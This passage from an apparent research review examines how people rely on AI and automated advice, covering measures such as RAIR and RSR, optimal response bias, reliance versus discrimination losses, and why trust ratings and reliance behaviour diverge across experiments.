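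| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline (p = .05), and the fall in RSR could easily have been due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues took the first group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 71.9% means that participants gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they gave in to right advice almost as often, 29.6% of the time. Together, the two scores suggest that participants were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, they gave in to wrong advice 30.5% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, which is a weak sign that they could tell the two apart, in a task where people did barely better than chance.

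RAIR and RSR therefore need to be read together, like the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Anything that makes people more willing to switch will tend to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern: explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only showed which features mattered, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested an AI that drew on several kinds of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave its advice as a single verdict and by 3.8 when it broke the advice down. Their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that explanations helped people distinguish the two.

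### How common the two-step method is, and what it changes

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Twenty of them recorded a decision before the advice appeared. The experiments used these measures, often several at once:

| Measure | Experiments (out of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 13 |
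| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance (refusing right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Accuracy where the first decision and the advice differed | 5 |

These counts make the field look more careful than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. Even among the experiments they included, researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up following wrong advice has over-relied, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, which ignores such cases. The remaining two looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

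Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a decision first "changes the task itself". People who have committed to an answer have already thought about the problem and may be reluctant to change their minds. That could explain why RAIR was so low in the hotel experiment. A two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how often people would follow the same advice if they saw it from the start, as operators usually do.

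The two-step method would also remove much of the benefit of a planning aid. Participants in the Recommender study took about 14 seconds to choose a vehicle alone and 11 or 12 seconds with advice. If they had to decide alone first, the aid could not save them time, and two decisions would barely fit within the 25-second limit. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting the first decision instead, with a model built from the choices of people who worked without advice. This leaves the task unchanged, but a prediction can't show what a particular operator would have done on a particular mission.

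### The best response bias

Researchers can still judge reliance against a standard in transparency experiments that show the advice immediately. Signal detection theory gives the response bias that would produce the best expected outcome for an operator, given how well they tell right advice from wrong. Researchers can use this to check whether the stronger tendency to agree with the advice under high transparency was a mistake.

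Let x be the operator's impression of Plan A on one mission. It averages +d′/2 when the advice is right and −d′/2 when it is wrong. Assume that impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. This is the equal-variance assumption, which the usual formulas for d′ and c already make. An impression of x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice. Before the operator sees anything, the odds that the advice is right are r ÷ (1 − r), where r is the agent's reliability. If refusing right advice costs 1 and accepting wrong advice costs k, the operator should accept when:

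e^(d′x) × r ÷ (1 − r) > k

Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

c* = ln[k(1 − r) ÷ r] ÷ d′

A more reliable agent makes c* more negative, so the operator should accept recommendations more readily. More serious consequences of misuse raise c*. A higher d′ brings c* closer to zero, because operators who can judge a recommendation well have less need to rely on the agent's general record.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
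|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Observed bias (c) | −.25 | −.39 |
| Best bias if k = 1 | −.61 | −.51 |
| Best bias if k = 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the Recommender's task, accepting wrong advice and refusing right advice both send the worse vehicle, so k = 1 is the natural value. At this value, participants leaned too little towards agreement with both displays, and their stronger lean under high transparency brought them closer to the best policy. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calls this lean a bias, which is technically correct but makes a sensible adjustment sound like a failing.

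Which display produces a bias closer to the best one depends on k. Suppose an agent identifies targets, and following wrong advice is three times as bad as refusing right advice (k = 3). The greater harm of misuse then exactly offsets the agent's 75% reliability, so the best bias is zero, and the bias under high transparency is further from it than the bias under low transparency. The two are equally far from the best bias when k is about 1.6. Even at k = 3, however, the high-transparency display is still the better one. If each refusal of right advice counts as 1 point and each acceptance of wrong advice as 3, then at the observed acceptance rates mistakes would total 27 points per 100 missions with high transparency and 31.5 with low.

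The distance between the observed and best values of c is also a poor measure of how much the bias matters. At k = 1, the model predicts that with the best bias, participants would get about 1.2 fewer missions wrong per 100 with low transparency and 0.1 fewer with high transparency. They got 13 to 18 per 100 wrong, mostly because they could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The bias mattered more when the Recommender reported being "highly" confident and was right 90% of the time. Participants were correct on about 88% of these missions, so judging each recommendation left them slightly below the 90% they would have scored by always agreeing. When the Recommender was only "somewhat" confident and right 60% of the time, judging each recommendation helped considerably. Participants were correct on about 82% of these missions, compared with the 60% they would have scored by always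 agreeing.

These calculations are approximate because they apply group averages to a formula for individuals, and because the usual correction for perfect scores shifts c. The assumption of equal variance may also be wrong. Some of the Recommender's mistakes are obvious and others are subtle, so impressions of wrong advice could easily vary more than impressions of right advice. The best cut-off would then be different, and researchers would need additional data, such as confidence ratings, to estimate it, because accept-or-refuse decisions alone would not be enough.

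### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation without assuming bell curves. They object to treating every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, because this can lead to contradictions. In some experiments, people with an AI's help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet most of their mistakes came from accepting its wrong advice, which would count as overreliance under that definition.

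Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. Whether that probability is too high or too low depends on what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, illustrated here with the operator from earlier, who is right on 83 missions alone and works with an agent that is right on 75. The assumption is that the information on the screen is enough to settle every disagreement.

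| Score | How to obtain it | Correct missions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the better of the two, here the operator | 83 |
| Benchmark | Follow whichever is better on each mission | 96 |
| Benchmark at the operator's reliance | Follow the agent as often as the operator did, but on the best missions for it | 94 |
| Actual performance | What the operator did | 88 |

The operator and the agent disagreed on 34 missions. A rational decision-maker would follow the agent on 13 of them (38%). The operator followed it on 11 (32%), which is slightly too few. If the operator had followed the agent on 11 missions where it was right, the operator would have scored 94. The 2 missions between 94 and 96 are the *reliance loss*, caused by following the agent too rarely. Following it on the wrong missions caused the *discrimination loss*, the 6 missions between 88 and 94.

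Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 13 missions here, giving a reliance loss of 15% and a discrimination loss of 46%. Telling this operator to trust the agent more would address only the reliance loss, the smaller of the two. Scoring losses in missions, points or money also avoids overstating differences in reliance that don't affect the outcome. For instance, if the person and the AI were both guessing, any level of reliance would do equally well.

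Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three published experiments shows how this changes the explanation for poor performance. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They found that explanations did not improve performance, and they suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning that it makes mistakes would not have helped much.

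In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by always following it, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Their own judgements added almost nothing, so even a perfectly rational person could barely have outperformed the AI. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a more accurate AI, but it's a poor test of whether they can tell good advice from bad.

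In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's immediately. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have led people to follow the AI at a better rate, without helping them choose when to follow it. This also supports the worry that the two-step method changes the reliance it is meant to measure.

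Estimating the benchmark is hard when every case is unique, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore treated each case as if its details revealed the correct answer, which sets the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which sets the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions. Their framework also allows only a choice between the person's recommendation and the AI's, so it does not suit operators who can edit a route or combine two plans.

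### Detecting poor reliance during the task

Researchers calculate all these scores after the mission, when they know which advice was right. Other researchers have tried to detect misplaced reliance as it happens and prompt the operator to reconsider. One reason, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, is that constantly monitoring information about an agent's reliability can increase people's workload.

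Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a way to detect overtrust and undertrust without a questionnaire. Researchers compare the probability that the agent will succeed (P_auto) with the probability that the person would succeed alone (P_man). A person overtrusts the agent if they delegate the task when P_man is higher, and undertrusts it if they do the task themselves when P_auto is higher. Researchers infer the person's beliefs from this choice, assuming that people delegate when they expect the agent to do better.

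An online experiment tested the part of the rule that covers overtrust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or examined a picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed this change to all participants. Participants who examined the pictures themselves were right more than 80% of the time throughout.

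Four groups also received a cue if they chose the drone during the storm and had chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea". Of the 194 people who started, 78 steered off course and did not get far enough, which left 116.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
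|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people did not significantly change their behaviour when the storm came, despite the indicator. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often, but only the group with the message did so significantly more than the group without cues. The message group also had higher sensitivity (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the 12-point gain with the message is about what the extra manual inspections should have produced. Inspecting every picture by hand during the storm would have given an expected accuracy of nearly 90%, so even the best group was far from the best available choice.

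The experiment is good evidence that a timely message can change what people do, but weaker evidence about trust. The message came close to telling people to choose differently, so they may have complied without revising their opinion of the drone. Manual inspection also took about 15 seconds, compared with about 10 for the drone, and participants had a time limit, so some may have used the drone knowing that it was less accurate.

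The rule can also misclassify a participant's mistake about their own ability as overtrust. Suppose a participant correctly believes that the drone is right 50% of the time, but thinks they would be right only 40% of the time when they would really be right 85% of the time. If they choose the drone, this counts as overtrust under the rule, although their view of the drone is accurate and they instead need a better idea of their own ability.

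Advice to be more careful has been less successful. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, combined low and high transparency with feedback on trust in a vehicle-selection task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they received feedback advising them to take their time and check the display carefully. Greater transparency improved the accuracy of their decisions, as in the earlier experiments, but the feedback neither improved accuracy nor made transparency more helpful.

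The two tasks left different room for improvement. In the storm, one option was clearly better, and a cue only had to push people towards it. In vehicle selection, the agent was usually right, and a reminder to check did not show which recommendations were wrong. If participants resembled those in the 2024 Recommender experiment, their overall tendency to accept or reject recommendations too often lost them at most about one mission in 100, so correcting it could hardly have produced a visible gain. They needed help telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which the fuller display gave them.

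Both approaches require knowing how reliable the agent is at that moment. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation to a US National Defense Industrial Association conference, describes an attempt to apply their rule to air combat, where nobody sets the software's reliability. The software flies the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot, who can take over at any time, does other work. The plan was to estimate trust from sensors such as heart-rate monitors and eye trackers, and from how often pilots took control or attended to other tasks. A separate assessor would judge the software by its record in similar situations.

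The team built a virtual-reality version with cues in the pilot's headset. One showed whether the software classed the aircraft's position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of sharp manoeuvres. Pilots found the position indicator useful, and some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and the manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the team had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Taylor reports pilots' opinions of a prototype but gives no figures on whether the cues led them to take over at better moments.

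Research on estimating trust without interrupting the operator is slightly more advanced. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for survivors, and modelled how each person's trust responded to the robots' performance. In the model, trust can rise and fall at different rates, and people who respond alike are grouped so that a new operator's trust can be estimated with few questions. These estimates could replace some of the questionnaires, but determining whether trust is too high or too low would still require predicting how well the robots and the operator would each perform next.

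## Why trust ratings and reliance come apart

A display can help people use an agent better without making them trust it more. The table shows the effects of fuller displays in the main experiments. "No change" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

| Experiment and displays compared | Rated trust | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
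| First IMPACT: plan only, or full explanation with uncertainty | Rose for the agent's decisions, not its analysis | Rose | Rose | No change |
| IMPACT follow-up: reasons only, or projections and uncertainty too | Rose for analysis; accounts differ on decisions | Rose | Rose | Slower |
| First RoboLeader: no reasons, or reasons | No change | No change | Rose | Similar for wrong advice |
| Second RoboLeader: no reasons, or reasons | No change | No change | No change | Similar for wrong advice |
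| Swarm: without or with transparency | Rose | Accuracy rose overall | Accuracy rose overall | Higher trust went with faster responses |
| Recommender, 2023: medium or high transparency | No change | Rose (strict measure) | No change | Faster |
| Recommender, 2024: low or high transparency | Rose | Rose | No change | Faster |
| Six Recommender experiments pooled | Rose | Rose | No change | Faster |

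More transparent displays usually raised correct acceptance and never lowered it. Correct rejection rose in both IMPACT experiments and the first RoboLeader experiment, but not with the Recommender, whose explanation is wrong whenever its advice is. The main exception, which is not in the table, is the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, where a more transparent display led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

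Trust ratings do not reliably show which of these happened. In the 2024 Recommender study, trust rose but people got no better at refusing wrong advice. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people got much better at refusing wrong advice, but their trust did not change significantly. No row shows a change in trust without a change in behaviour.

Trust ratings and reliance may differ partly because transparency has a smaller effect on trust than on behaviour. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, among participants who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised correct acceptance by 0.70 standard deviations and trust by only 0.34. Among those who saw labels, acceptance rose by 0.57 and trust did not change significantly. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, acceptance rose by 0.46 and trust by 0.21, and the rise in trust just missed significance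 (p = .051). An experiment large enough to detect the change in behaviour can easily miss a change in trust half that size. The 2023 Recommender experiment had about 97 people per display and would have missed a trust effect of 0.3 standard deviations nearly half the time.

### How well trust predicts reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which it calls "dependence". The average correlation between the two across people was low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

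*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), which appears to be an earlier version of the review, lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, ranging from −.23 to .71. Their average is .15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Weighting the correlations by the number of participants gives about .17, so large and small studies found similar correlations on average. The .71 comes from an experiment with six people, too few for it to be statistically significant.

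Trust can influence reliance even when the two correlate weakly. If nearly everyone accepts nine out of ten correct recommendations, reliance varies too little for anything to predict it well. The Recommender experiments may have this problem. Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 participants and found that trust correlated strongly with how usable participants found the Recommender. They describe no moderate or strong correlation between trust and either correct acceptance or correct rejection.

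Trust and reliance tend to rise together when researchers make the automation more reliable. Patton found this trend in every such study she reviewed, and Patton and Wickens calculated that trust rose twice as fast as reliance. That ratio depends on how one compares a rating scale with a percentage, but it is plausible that trust rises more, because reliance often starts near its ceiling. When Gegoff and colleagues raised reliability from 65% to 90%, trust rose by about a fifth of the rating scale, while strict correct acceptance, already at 88%, rose by five percentage points. People also tend to underestimate reliable automation and so rely on it less than they should, according to Wiegmann and colleagues (2001) and others whom Patton cites.

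*The Role of Trust as a Mediator* reports an experiment in which 44 people flew a flight simulation while responding to a signalling system that was 60% or 90% reliable. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session, so that the rating would come before the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on agreement, meaning that people agreed more with the more reliable system partly because they trusted it more and partly for reasons the trust rating did not capture.

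### Self-confidence, workload, risk and effort

One reason trust ratings and reliance can differ is that reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. If two operators both rate their trust in an agent at 70 out of 100, one who rates their own ability at 85 has good reason to work alone, while one who rates it at 50 has good reason to use the agent. Lee and Moray did much of the early work on this idea, including a 1994 experiment in which people controlled a simulated pasteurisation plant with bonuses at stake. Researchers have generally found that people use automation more the further their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

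Patton tested the idea in three experiments where people could choose whether to use an automated aid. In a warehouse management task, people with more trust and less self-confidence used the aid more. Making the task harder did not change how much they used the aid, but it did not change their self-confidence either. When the task was to detect hostile ships, use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how demanding people felt the task was and on changes in the gap between their trust and self-confidence.

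Self-confidence can be badly wrong. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's accuracy without automation did not correlate with how much they used the automation. Experts make the same kind of mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who answered questions in teams, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were especially prone to this, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

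Researchers running transparency experiments seldom ask participants how well they think they would do alone, so the results can't show whether a display changed reliance by changing their self-confidence. Gegoff and colleagues took a similar measure by asking participants how confident they were in each decision. Transparency made no difference to confidence in correct decisions, but participants made those decisions with the Recommender's help. Training may also affect self-confidence. Participants in these studies first practise without the Recommender, and Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues (2000) in which people who started with manual work felt more confident in their own performance.

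High workload can make people rely on an agent regardless of how much they trust it. Patton cites Biros and colleagues (2004) and several later studies as finding that reliance tends to grow as tasks become harder. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) provide an example in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, answer communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the simulator prompted them to do so when their performance dropped.

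The aviators filled in the Jian checklist after every trial, and their scores predicted neither how long they used the automation nor whether they accepted its prompts. Workload did predict acceptance, averaging 20.8 on the simulator's scale when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not (p < .001). The null result for trust is only weak evidence against a relationship, because a simple correlation across 17 people has to reach about .48 to be significant. A true correlation of .15, like the average in Patton's review, would almost certainly not be detected.

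Task difficulty can push trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a harder task may make people rely on automation because they are struggling, while the automation also makes more mistakes, which damage their trust. Patton found only three suitable studies of workload, and they disagreed. In one of them, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), people under higher workload trusted the automation less but also looked at it less, so a researcher who took fewer glances as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

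People who trust advice equally may rely on it differently depending on the risk, because the same doubt matters more when a mistake has worse consequences. In a study by Loft and colleagues, participants checked advice more often when a wrong choice carried a larger penalty. Findings on the effect of risk conflict, however. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites one experiment in which people relied less on suggestions when errors had serious consequences, and another in which riskier situations did not reduce reliance on navigation advice.

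In a driving simulator study, Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people use an automated car on a sunny motorway and then in heavy rain. During the second drive, the car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. They trusted the car less, watched the road more and took control more often than in the first drive. Trust and reliance both fell, perhaps because the drifting gave drivers a reason to doubt the car itself. The sunny drive also always came first, so the study cannot isolate the effect of risk.

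Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust affects reliance only when people clearly have a choice about relying on the automation and take some risk by doing so. If they are right, a laboratory task with little at stake will tend to produce weak correlations between trust and reliance, no matter how good the questionnaire is.

The relationship between trust and checking also depends on how much effort checking takes. Patton separates checks that take work from quick glances. In Pak and colleagues' study of a health aid, people had to click to reveal extra information and then interpret it, and those who trusted the aid more checked it more (r = .35). In studies where people only had to look across at the automation, those who trusted it more looked less (average r = −.31).

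Patton suggests on this basis that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is weak, since the −.31 comes from three correlations in two studies, one of which had six participants. Effort also affects how much people read, even when the information is easy to get. Tatasciore and colleagues put the fuller display one click away, with no delay or clutter, and people still did not use it on most missions. The researchers think this was because the fuller display gave people more to process.

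### Ratings and behaviour on different scales

Trust may also seem unrelated to reliance because researchers measure the two over different periods. In the 2024 Recommender study, one trust rating covered 100 decisions, so it could not show whether trust changed with the Recommender's confidence labels, as acceptance did. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, the two displays alternated at random within a block, so the researchers could not tell which display a trust rating referred to and had to leave that experiment out of their pooled result for trust.

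*Measurement of Trust in Automation* argues that occasional ratings are a poor way to measure a changing process. Ebinger and colleagues instead asked drivers to rate their trust eight times per drive. In the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust dropped at once and recovered gradually. Their monitoring also rose at once but fell again as soon as the swerving stopped, so for a while they trusted the car less than before without watching it any more closely. A researcher who compared one trust rating with average monitoring over the drive would have missed this.

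A rating can also be too general for the choice it is supposed to predict. The Army aviators gave one trust score per trial for automation that could take over any of four tasks. Across the experiment, they had 68 chances to hand over each task, and they handed over resource management 59 times but communications only 25 times, so no single score could have predicted both. Gor and colleagues saw a similar split in their trivia tournament. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering on its own and still see its suggestions in later rounds, and a team might reasonably distrust an AI's timing but value its knowledge.

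The third difficulty is statistical. Most of the evidence on trust and reliance compares different people, but designers usually want to know what happens when one person's trust changes. The answers can differ completely, as three imaginary operators show:

| Operator | Trust with old and new display | Recommendations accepted with old and new display |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, then 60 | 80%, then 90% |
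| B | 60, then 80 | 70%, then 80% |
| C | 80, then 100 | 60%, then 70% |

Each operator accepts more advice after their trust rises. But across the three operators' average scores, the correlation between trust and acceptance is −1. The most trusting operator accepts the least advice, perhaps because operator A has less confidence in their own judgement than C does. Patton's average of .15 is also a correlation between people. It is good evidence that a questionnaire can't be used to predict which operators will rely most on an agent, but much weaker evidence about whether raising an operator's trust would change what they do.

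*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* sets out a design better suited to that second question. One group's automation gets worse over time and the other's gets better. The researchers expected trust to fall in both groups, because early failures would prevent the second group from building much trust. If reliance follows trust, it should also fall in both groups, but if it follows reliability, it should rise in the group whose automation improves.

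### Is behaviour a measure of trust?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the gap between trust ratings and reliance. Ranes and colleagues argue that the field should develop trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief". An earlier Army review, led by Ranes, rated behavioural measures the best suited to aviation medicine. Such measures are useful in practice because a simulator can log behaviour continuously without interrupting anyone, and because what aviators do affects safety more directly than what they write on a form.

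The comparison table supports part of this argument. In the first RoboLeader experiment and the 2023 Recommender experiment, behavioural measures showed benefits that trust ratings did not. But the table also shows why behaviour cannot serve as a measure of trust. In the first IMPACT experiment, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, so treating following advice as trust would mean that their trust both rose and fell. A researcher who wanted a single behavioural measure would have to pick one of the table's columns, and the result would often depend on which one.

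Ranes and colleagues had to measure trust and use separately to find that trust did not predict use. From the logs alone, they would have seen that aviators accepted more prompts under high workload, and they might have concluded that busy aviators trust automation more.

Patton disagrees, arguing that reliance is not trust and that researchers should report both, along with the correlation between them. A 2021 presentation published by the US National Academies also warns researchers not to use trust as a proxy for reliance, even though trust is easy to measure. Patton adds that trust matters even when it does not change reliance, because an overloaded operator who has to depend on an agent they distrust may feel more stress and take attention away from other work to keep watching it.

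This position fits the table better, since the mismatches are visible only where researchers recorded both trust and reliance. It is still incomplete, because recording both doesn't explain why they differ, and few of the experiments in the table measured self-confidence, perceived risk or checking. Correct acceptance and correct rejection are enough for someone who only needs to choose between two displays. Trust ratings become useful when a researcher wants to explain the choice or predict how people will feel about working with the agent.

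Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers in both camps often measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, even though the two concepts are different. The researchers change how trustworthy a system is and record how much people rely on it. Benk and Sokol also think that the idea of calibrated trust fails for decisions with no known right answer. That objection hardly applies to the experiments in the table, where the researchers fixed the right answer in advance.

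No column in the table measures trust calibration, because none compares trust with reliability, yet several research teams describe their results as better calibration. Gegoff and colleagues varied reliability, so their experiment allowed a direct test. They concluded that the fuller display improved trust calibration because, with it, lower reliability no longer reduced strict correct acceptance. Better calibration should also have widened the gap in trust between the 65% and 90% reliable versions. That gap was 1.07 standard deviations with the medium display and 1.27 with the fuller one, but the difference was not significant (F < 1). The fuller display helped people judge the Recommender's information, but there is no good evidence that it brought their trust in the Recommender closer to the level its reliability warranted.
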